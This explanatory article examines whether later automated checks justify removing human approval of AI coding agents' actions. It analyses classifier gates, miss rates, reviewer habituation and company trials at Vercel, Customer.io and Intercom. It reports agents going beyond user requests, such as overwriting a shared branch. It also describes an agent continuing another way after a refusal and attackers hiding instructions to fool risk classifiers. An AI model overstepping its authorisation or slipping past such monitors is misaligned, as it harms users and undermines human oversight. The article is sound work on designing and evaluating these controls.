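# When later automated checks are used to justify removing human approval of AI agent actions

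## Approval gates, later checks and the argument for dropping the gate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. It edits files, runs commands and queries databases, then reads the results and picks its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex came with approval gates as a safeguard. At an approval gate, the software pauses before a risky step until a person clicks to allow or refuse it.

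During 2026 the makers of these tools made many such gates optional, and Anthropic turned the main one off by default. Teams that drop a gate often justify it by saying that tests, a monitor, a way to undo the change or a backup will catch mistakes later. Each of these is a later check, an automated control that acts after the point where the gate stood. The justification is sometimes right, but it combines several claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true. A single example shows most of these claims.

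### One database migration, from proposal to production

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a customer table that has two columns for telephone numbers, "phone" and "mobile". The company wants only one column. The agent writes a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and often the data in it. The script copies "mobile" into "phone" wherever "phone" is empty, then deletes the "mobile" column. This erases the mobile numbers of customers who gave both.

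Asking for a plan before any code exists would not reveal the fault to the developer, because the plan would leave out the detail that causes it. The plan would read something like "merge the two phone columns and drop the old one", which is what the developer wanted.

Next the agent writes the script and tries to run it, and a permission prompt appears. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Someone who reads the script at this prompt could notice the condition about empty fields. The stakes depend on whether the agent can reach a test copy of the database or the production database (the live one that customers use). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions attempted migrations against a production database among the company's own incidents.

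A replacement check is an automated control that takes the gate's place and decides before the action runs. Claude Code uses a classifier, a second model that decides which proposed actions may run. In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the software removes the agent's prose and the results its tools returned. This keeps the agent from arguing its way past the check and keeps hostile text on web pages away from the classifier. However, the classifier also wouldn't receive a query result showing that thousands of customers had two numbers. The default rules against irreversible loss and changes to shared systems might still block the migration, although the user's request to remove the column could count in favor of allowing it.

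If the script has not touched the live database yet, the agent opens a pull request, a set of code changes that others can review before they are merged into the shared code. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change. These will pass if the test database holds a handful of invented customers with one number each. A colleague, a model or both then review the code; inside OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request. Branch protection is a group of repository settings that block a merge unless specified approvals and checks are present. But according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check with the status "skipped" still satisfies the rule, and the restrictions do not apply to administrators by default.

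In a staged rollout, engineers release a merged change to a small share of systems first (the "canary") and extend it to the rest only if no problems appear. This works well for application code, but not for a single shared database, where deleting a column deletes it for everybody. Monitoring typically tracks error rates and response times, which may not change when a phone number disappears. A rollback returns the software to its previous version and might restore the "mobile" column, but not the data in it. The data then has to come from a backup, which works only if last night's copy ran, someone knows how to restore from it, and a customer complains before the company discards the old copies.

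The example is deliberately a difficult case. A migration with a syntax error would fail in CI within a minute, so no person would need to catch it. Many mistakes are like that, so the argument for relying on later checks deserves serious consideration.

Each control along this path is a layer, and its miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. If a check crashes or times out, a fail-closed check stops the action, while a fail-open check lets it proceed. Claude Code's classifier fails closed in at least one respect, since the software denies an action when the classifier's server returns no verdict. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces failing open to designers who want a product to "fail functional" to keep administration and support costs down. This leaves an administrator believing that a protection is working when it is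 not.

### Layers with holes in them

The standard picture of a series of imperfect layers comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error* (2000), Reason compared the defences of hospitals, power plants and other hazardous systems to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from slips by people on the spot, while others come from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. The idea that holes rarely line up assumes that they open and close at random, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* states. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns against taking this for granted. In its example, three separate checks guard against surgery on the wrong part of the body, but one emergency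 can defeat all three because everyone is in a hurry and the patient may be unconscious.

When one fault or shared dependency disables several layers at once, engineers call it a common cause. Correlated failure is the broader term for any case where layers miss the same things more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a person at the gate misses half of all harmful actions and the later tests miss a fifth. The effect of removing the person depends on how much the person's misses overlap with the tests'. If the two miss independently, the joint miss rate, the share that every layer lets through, is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and removing the person doubles it to 20%. If the person misses everything the tests miss, the joint rate is already 20%, and removing the person doesn't change it. If the person catches everything the tests miss, the joint rate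 is zero, and removing the person raises it to 20%.

The two miss rates are the same in all of these cases, so a team cannot tell from them whether the gate is worth keeping. The team needs the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the actions missed by one layer that another layer stops. In the three cases here, the person catches 50%, none and all of the actions that the tests miss. One way to measure this rate is to plant known errors, called seeded faults, and see which layers catch them.

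### Replacing, removing or moving the person

"We dropped human approval" can describe quite different decisions.

A team may replace the human approver with an automated check that still runs before each action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change and cited tests in which the mode's classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. Permission prompts return after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though organisations set up for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

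*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, which limits it to certain files and commands, and a separate agent judges its requests to step outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 required leaving the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. The reviewer does not see actions that stay inside the sandbox.

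GitHub, where many teams keep their code, now lets an automated review replace a human approval before a merge. Since September 1, 2026, an approval from its Copilot reviewer can count toward the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, new commits cancel the approval, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so a team could let Copilot approve documentation and keep migrations for people. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. With both features on, Copilot may write a change and also supply the required approval, so a rule that once guaranteed a human reader may no longer do so, even though its wording is the same.

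The clearest defence of removing human approval without putting another check in its place comes from Lopopolo (2026). *Harness engineering* describes an OpenAI team whose product consists entirely of code written by Codex. People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that where agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low throughput. That qualification is fair, but the policy also depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected, which varies from one change to the next, even in the same repository. A wrong label on a button takes minutes to fix, while the lost phone numbers may be impossible to recover.

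GitHub's March 2026 change is narrower, and unusual because the gate it removes comes before the tests. When Copilot's coding agent opens a pull request, the automated workflows that run the tests wait for a person to approve them. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub lets administrators remove that wait because it delays test results. Approval remains the default. Without the gate, the tests run sooner, and human review before the merge can stay in place. But GitHub had required approval because workflows may hold access tokens and other secrets. If the agent's code misuses them, it does so during the test run, before any reviewer has opened the pull request, so the tests offer little protection against that harm.

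Finally, a team may keep human review but move it to a different point in the process. Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and start auto mode with the same choice. People seem to look harder at plans than at single permission requests. By Anthropic's count, they reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Lopopolo's engineers now set priorities, write acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. A person can also audit a random sample of finished actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, lists review after execution among the common patterns of oversight. It also describes escalation, where the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, halts it and brings in a person. The timing of the review determines what the reviewer can see and do. Someone who reads only the migration's plan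 won't see the condition about empty fields, and an auditor will see it only after the column is gone.

Evidence for one of these decisions is not evidence for the others. An experiment in which a classifier outperforms tired people at a permission prompt is a good reason to consider using the classifier, but it doesn't justify removing the check and relying on backups. Vendors set limits even on replacement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the migration is one such change.

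### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for removing a gate because later checks exist needs all of the following:

1. The gate stops little and costs much.
2. The later check catches the errors that the person would have caught.
3. It catches them in time.
4. People and agents behave no differently once the gate has gone.
5. The check is really running.

The sections that follow examine each premise in turn.

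The problems that approval gates cause give considerable support to the argument for dropping them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox, or write rules so broad that any command beginning with "python" is allowed. Others approve commands they do not understand. This is partly due to habituation, the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. A gate that leads people to such workarounds can leave a team worse off than a lighter control would.

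The more the person at the gate catches, the more the argument depends on its second and third premises. If the person caught nothing, the later check would have nothing to take over, and its quality would hardly affect the decision. Replacing the person with a classifier at the gate does not require the third premise, because the classifier acts before the harm, but it still requires the second.

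The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook because comparing miss rates means treating everyone's habits as fixed, and they may not be. People sometimes take less care because they believe a protection is in place, which is called risk compensation. For example, a reviewer might skim a migration because they expect the tests to catch anything serious. If the tests' author was relying on the reviewer in the same way, both layers are weaker than one would expect from their earlier records.

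The fifth needs stating, even though it sounds obvious, because a skipped test can satisfy a merge rule, an administrator can bypass that rule, and a backup job can fail for weeks before anyone tries to restore the data.

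## How many harmful actions human approval stops

The premise that human approval stops few harmful actions rests largely on one experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Usage data can show how often people approve requests, but this experiment measured how often they refuse a command they should refuse.

### One dangerous command in a working session

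A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and let through only six of the 143 that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

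With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points in either direction. The design is a bigger worry because Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it wanted customers to give up. Its announcement also doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones there were, so readers cannot judge how hard they were to recognise.

The testers also worked in a disposable environment, so they lost nothing by approving a harmful action, whereas a developer who approves the deletion of a directory on their own laptop may lose a week's work. Some testers may therefore have seen the danger and approved the action anyway, which would make the human figure too low. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, which would make it too high. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them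 "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog.

To match the classifier on these commands, people facing real stakes would have to stop more than six times as many as they did in the experiment, which seems unlikely. Willison had predicted a security disaster with coding agents for 2026, yet he readily accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But a team that wants to drop human approval and rely on backups needs to know how many dangerous commands people stop, because it isn't choosing between a person and a classifier. If people working on their own systems stop 40% of dangerous commands, the classifier still stops more, but removing human approval loses three times as much protection as the experiment implies.

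The decline over a session may reflect differences between testers as well as fatigue. Testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so the group that had passed 50 prompts may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Even early in a session, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

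A smaller experiment gave a much higher figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or refuse every action of an assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Like Anthropic's testers, they had nothing at stake, so a lack of stakes cannot by itself explain Anthropic's 13.6%. However, Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of familiar actions, such as reading private messages, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the user's request, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad shell command among ordinary ones.

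The results also varied widely by action. Only 20.6% of Yan's participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. Because the task hadn't authorised the call, a single catch rate counts it as one miss, the same as a deleted database, even though it does far less damage.

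### What the prompt contains and how often it appears

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people aren't reading the prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Trębacz and colleagues report that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, and boredom can't explain that rate. An approval rate is very weak evidence of what share of harmful requests a reviewer misses, unless one also knows how many of the requests were harmful.

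Users of the same product reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are capable of saying no. A plan is written in ordinary prose and usually comes before the work starts, when the user is thinking about what they want. A permission prompt often contains a shell command and interrupts the user while they are doing something else, and they may get hundreds in a day. This suggests that what people are asked, and how often, matters as much as who is asked.

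Many of the rejected plans were probably safe, since rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions. People can also pay attention to a proposal without judging it independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an experiment in which 50 analysts did a statistical task with help from a coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's talking points. These choices weren't errors, because both options were defensible, but an agent's plan can influence the person reviewing it in the same way.

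Changing what the prompt contains can make a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built cases in which the request looks innocent by itself. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

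Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four versions of an approval prompt. With a conventional short description, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth version arranged the same facts around the action's overall consequence, and the volunteers who used it approved 24.2%. With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two versions could be chance. The reduction from supplying the facts is larger and more convincing.

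But the fuller prompt took longer to read. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take 55 minutes, so a team has time for prompts like these only if it asks much less often. Asking less often may also be safer in itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that sending every request to a tiring reviewer can let more harm through than sending only some of them.

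Yan's data show no such benefit over a short session. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that answered all 18 prompts. The session took about 11 minutes, so this result is weak evidence about developers who have been answering prompts for hours.

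### When the prompt never appears

Human approval also stops nothing if the user has turned it off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. If people stop 13.6% of harmful actions when a prompt appears, and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the bypassed sessions alone lower the overall figure to about 10%, and broad permission rules lower it further.

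*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and lists problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented damage.

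Refusing a request may not stop the action either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, quotes an interviewee who refused several requests and saw the agent continue another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. Anthropic's experiment counted a refusal as a success, which is reasonable for a planted command that the agent wasn't trying to run, but in real work the agent may try the same thing in a different form.

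People can also stop an agent without an approval prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers an Anthropic study of real use, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. The increase seems modest, since The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the same users don't intervene much more often. Counting only the actions people reject at approval prompts therefore misses some of what they prevent, provided they are watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt.

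### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use, where people's own code was at risk. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity Anthropic tested.

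These percentages may not be comparable, because they are shares of flagged sessions and the pipeline may flag the two modes differently. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if an attempt blocked by the classifier is enough for the pipeline to flag a session, because the flagged auto sessions would then include more harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many of them the pipeline flagged.

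Auto mode was still optional, so users had also chosen their mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions would include more of the work where a mistake would be serious. The comparison gives some support to auto mode, but it can't show what share of harmful actions people catch, because it leaves out the ones they refused.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

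Reviewers' attention might also decline over months. To look for such a decline, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people reviewing pull requests that agents such as Copilot, Devin and Codex had written for public GitHub repositories. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and together they made 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

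The obvious alternative explanation is that the agents improved. All the main ones received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues note that pull requests didn't get smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code, but the same pattern would be expected if only the agents' code was getting better.

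Their more relevant argument comes from modelling each reviewer separately. Approval tended to rise with the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed, and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience also increases with the date, and a median of 17 reviews per person isn't much data for separating the two effects. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case the code they received would improve with their experience.

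Yu and colleagues favour habituation partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Habituation is a plausible explanation, particularly given the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but they haven't established it. They also didn't measure how many harmful changes got through review. Even in the last tenth of reviews, fewer than half ended in approval, compared with 97% at permission prompts.

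### One classifier, many miss rates

A check's miss rate depends on the set of harmful actions used to measure it. The classifier that missed 11% of the commands in the August experiment had missed 17% of 52 real cases in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and measured an 81% miss rate, which they attribute to the very different workload.

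| Check | Harmful cases | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic, March |
| Claude Code auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | Anthropic, August |
| Claude Code auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands planted in 1,053 sessions | 11% | Anthropic, August |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Anthropic, March |
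| Claude Code auto mode | Actions from 128 ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Generated prompt-injection attacks | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Generated cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 11% and 17% figures may not reflect a real difference in performance. The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic.

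There is good reason, however, to expect more misses on the real cases. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR", which sounds a little like permission, and the agent might overwrite the history of a shared branch. A dangerous command that an experimenter inserts into an unrelated session is less likely to follow an instruction that could be mistaken for permission.

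The result also depends on what counts as harmful. When Trębacz and colleagues counted only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers, Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions in material the agent reads). When they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Most of the additional misses were actions the reviewer rated too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed with that rating.

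Some tests of an automated check also measure how well the model itself resists attacks. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But even without auto mode, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, so there were few attacks left for the classifier to stop.

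The 52 real cases cannot show how often people miss harmful actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Every refused action was therefore one that a person caught, and any harmful action that nobody noticed is missing from the set. Comparing the classifier's 17% with the testers' 86% would mean comparing different checks on different actions. Anthropic was more cautious in its March post, where it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Neither its August experiment nor the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues tested such a person on a production system they were responsible for.

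## What companies measured after they stopped requiring approval

Some software companies no longer require a person's approval before certain code changes merge, and a few have published results from their production systems. This approval was part of code review, where the reviewer sees a finished change and can take hours over it, unlike someone answering a permission prompt. The companies counted what went wrong afterwards and didn't plant dangerous changes as a test, so their figures depend on how many bad changes there were and whether anyone noticed them.

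Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published the most detail. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a large repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. It receives over 400 pull requests a week, and each one used to need human approval. Pull requests waited an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and merging. Reviewers approved more than half without commenting, and 18% in under five minutes.

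### How Vercel chose which changes could skip review

Vercel built a classifier on Google's Gemini model that reads a pull request's title, description and code, then labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and still need human review. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off count as low risk. The model has to quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that the label is based on the code and not just the title. Whatever the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to certain protected paths always need human review. If the model fails or returns unusable output, the pull request goes to a person. This is fail-closed in the sense used here, because the change waits for approval, although Vercel calls it "fail-open".

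As Phamous and colleagues describe it, the classifier rates how much damage a change could do but doesn't look for bugs. When a low-risk change skips review, the only remaining check for bugs is therefore whatever tests the repository runs.

The rollout had three phases. In the first, the classifier displayed its labels without affecting anything while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its prompt. In the second, it posted its label and reasoning on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, low-risk changes were approved automatically, which satisfied branch protection, although authors could still ask a colleague for a review.

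Before starting, Vercel also set conditions for ending the trial. It would stop if more than 5.1% of changes needed reverting (undoing with a further change), three times the usual 1.7%. It would also stop if rollbacks of the running site exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against the experiment. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the revert limit was very loose for low-risk changes, because the 1.7% came from changes of every kind. The limit would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 changes that skipped review, when two or three would have been expected from the revert rate among reviewed low-risk changes.

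### Zero reverts in 671 changes

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review and two of the 513 (0.39%) that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues call these rates the same and conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference". That is literally true, but a trial of this size could have detected only a large difference.

Vercel calculated that zero reverts in 671 unreviewed changes is compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 0.6%, about one and a half times the reviewed group's 0.39%. The 0.39% is very uncertain because it rests on two reverts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The trial found no rise in reverts, but it didn't establish that the two rates are equal or that unreviewed changes were safer. If the two reverts had fallen at random among all 1,184 low-risk changes, both would have landed in the reviewed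 group about 19% of the time. Vercel would have needed roughly 6,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39%.

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group, but it doesn't seem to have assigned changes at random. They make up 43% of the low-risk changes, the same share that received a voluntary review. Authors probably ask for a review more often when they are unsure, which would make the unreviewed group look safer than it would if they had no choice. Because 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, the trial mostly compared no review with a silent review, and it is weak evidence about what a careful reviewer would have found.

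The 58% in the title, which Phamous and colleagues present as a share of all pull requests, doesn't match the trial results. In the trial, 57% of low-risk changes skipped review and all high-risk changes required it, so less than 57% of all changes must have skipped it. The 58% either comes from a different period or counts only low-risk changes.

A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Engineers often repair a fault with another change instead, and some faults stay hidden for months. If a script deletes customers' mobile numbers and nobody complains until the following year, the revert count for the trial will still be zero. Phamous and colleagues don't say how long they followed each change after it merged.

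Vercel's other safety measure was the number of rollbacks, which fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Over a month, that would be about eight rollbacks instead of 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Vercel also traced each rollback to the change that triggered it and found that no unreviewed change was responsible, which is more informative than the drop in rollbacks.

### Rare disasters and mislabelled changes

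The trial is almost no help in estimating the rate of rare disasters, though a single disaster could do more damage than all the reverts in dozens of such trials. Suppose that one unreviewed change in 10,000 would expose or destroy customer data. A run of 671 changes would contain no such disaster 94% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 unreviewed changes in a row without a disaster, or around 45 trials of this size.

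A disaster is more likely to come from a dangerous change wrongly labelled low risk than from a change to a button's colour. Phamous and colleagues report that the classifier marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, so it marks the other 7% and 8% as low risk. Some of these may be harmless, such as a reworded message on the login page, and the rule for protected paths will send others to a person anyway. But the classifier defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, so it is most likely to miss changes whose danger is hard to see.

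Someone could also try to deceive the classifier by hiding instructions in a change. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar authors, and tests the classifier against three kinds of attack each time it deploys. Phamous and colleagues say that a successful attack could, at worst, get one low-risk change approved automatically. That understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low risk.

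### The change that a person approved

Phamous and colleagues report that only one rollback during the trial involved an incident. The cause was a change to a redirect in the site's middleware, the code that handles a visitor's request before it reaches a page. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, but a person reviewed and approved it.

The incident is a fair point against relying on human approval, and it fits the tester experiment, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the classifier hadn't found the fault either. It put the change in a category with hundreds of harmless ones and, as designed, passed it to a person, a step that prevents harm only if that person finds what is wrong.

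Vercel has some evidence that its reviewers got better at reviewing high-risk changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes waited nine hours for a first review, down from almost 25, and the share of high-risk changes whose reviews raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Dropping mandatory review may not have caused that rise. The 27.2% comes from 261 high-risk changes in what the report calls "stage 2". If that means the second phase, people still had to review everything, so the rise must have come from the visible risk labels and not from a lighter workload. Any team could then get the same benefit while keeping mandatory review. Reviewers still gave 11.9% of high-risk changes a cursory approval, barely down from 12.4%.

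### The argument from reviewers' time

Vercel's decision can still be a good one even if review prevents a few reverts. Reviewer hours are limited, and an hour spent on a stylesheet can't be spent on a change to the login system. Low-risk changes rarely fail whether or not anyone reads them, and reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of them. Even at the top of the confidence interval, skipping review would lead to about six reverts per thousand low-risk changes. The median unreviewed change merged in half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for the median reviewed one. If reverting a bad change takes minutes and reviewers use the saved time to read risky changes more carefully, the company may well end up safer.

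That argument is much better than the report's claim that mandatory review was "theater" because 52% of reviews produced nothing. A review that produces nothing, like a high approval rate, doesn't show that nobody was reading, and the other 48% of reviews did produce something.

The argument also depends on errors staying easy to undo once people change how they work. At Vercel, pull requests per author rose by 46%, so a constant error rate would mean more errors in total. Peak merging time moved from mid-afternoon to 6–10 p.m., and weekend merges became more common. Fewer colleagues may be around at those times to notice that something has broken.

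A team can rely on later checks more safely by limiting which actions skip human approval. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes an agent that merges updates to third-party code libraries overnight. The agent merges only routine minor updates, and only when the required checks pass and the repository has tests capable of catching a regression.

### Customer.io and Intercom

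Other companies have replaced the reviewer with agents that do look for bugs. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes the system at Customer.io, which makes software that businesses use to message their customers. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes its system in *AI is approving our pull requests*. The fullest account of Anthropic's system is *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer.

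| Company | What replaced the person | What still needs a person | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel (Phamous and colleagues) | A classifier that sorts changes by risk | High-risk changes, protected paths, changes to 100 or more files | No reverts in 671 unreviewed changes, two in 513 reviewed ones |
| Customer.io (Bates) | An automated reviewer that weighs complexity, risk and evidence such as tests | Architecture, infrastructure and breaking changes | No production incidents from more than 500 changes in three months |
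| Intercom (Intercom) | Several agents, each checking one aspect of the change | Changes the agents don't approve, and any change for which an engineer wants a human review | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes |
| Anthropic (Clinton) | Several agents, with people checking a sample of approvals afterwards | Regulated and critical code, including some entire codebases | About a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents would have been caught |

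Customer.io's system first measures a change's complexity by counting the lines, files and components it affects. It raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions or encryption. It considers tests, feature flags and rollback plans only after that. These can increase confidence in a change but never lower its complexity rating, so an agent can't make a sweeping change look simple by attaching a lot of tests.

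Bates gives an example of a bug that the automated reviewer caught. A developer needed to send each user's ID and activity to an outside service, and reused an existing data object that contained them. The object also contained the user's full record, including name and email address, so the service would have stored personal data it should never have received. The code was valid and passed its tests, and a hurried person could easily miss the problem. The reviewer found it by tracing where the data went.

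The system now approves over 60% of Customer.io's pull requests, and the median merge time for those changes is 33 minutes, down from 3.5 hours. There were no incidents in 500 changes, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, and Bates doesn't say how often changes approved by people had caused incidents. If that rate was one in a thousand, 500 changes without an incident would be the most likely result under either system.

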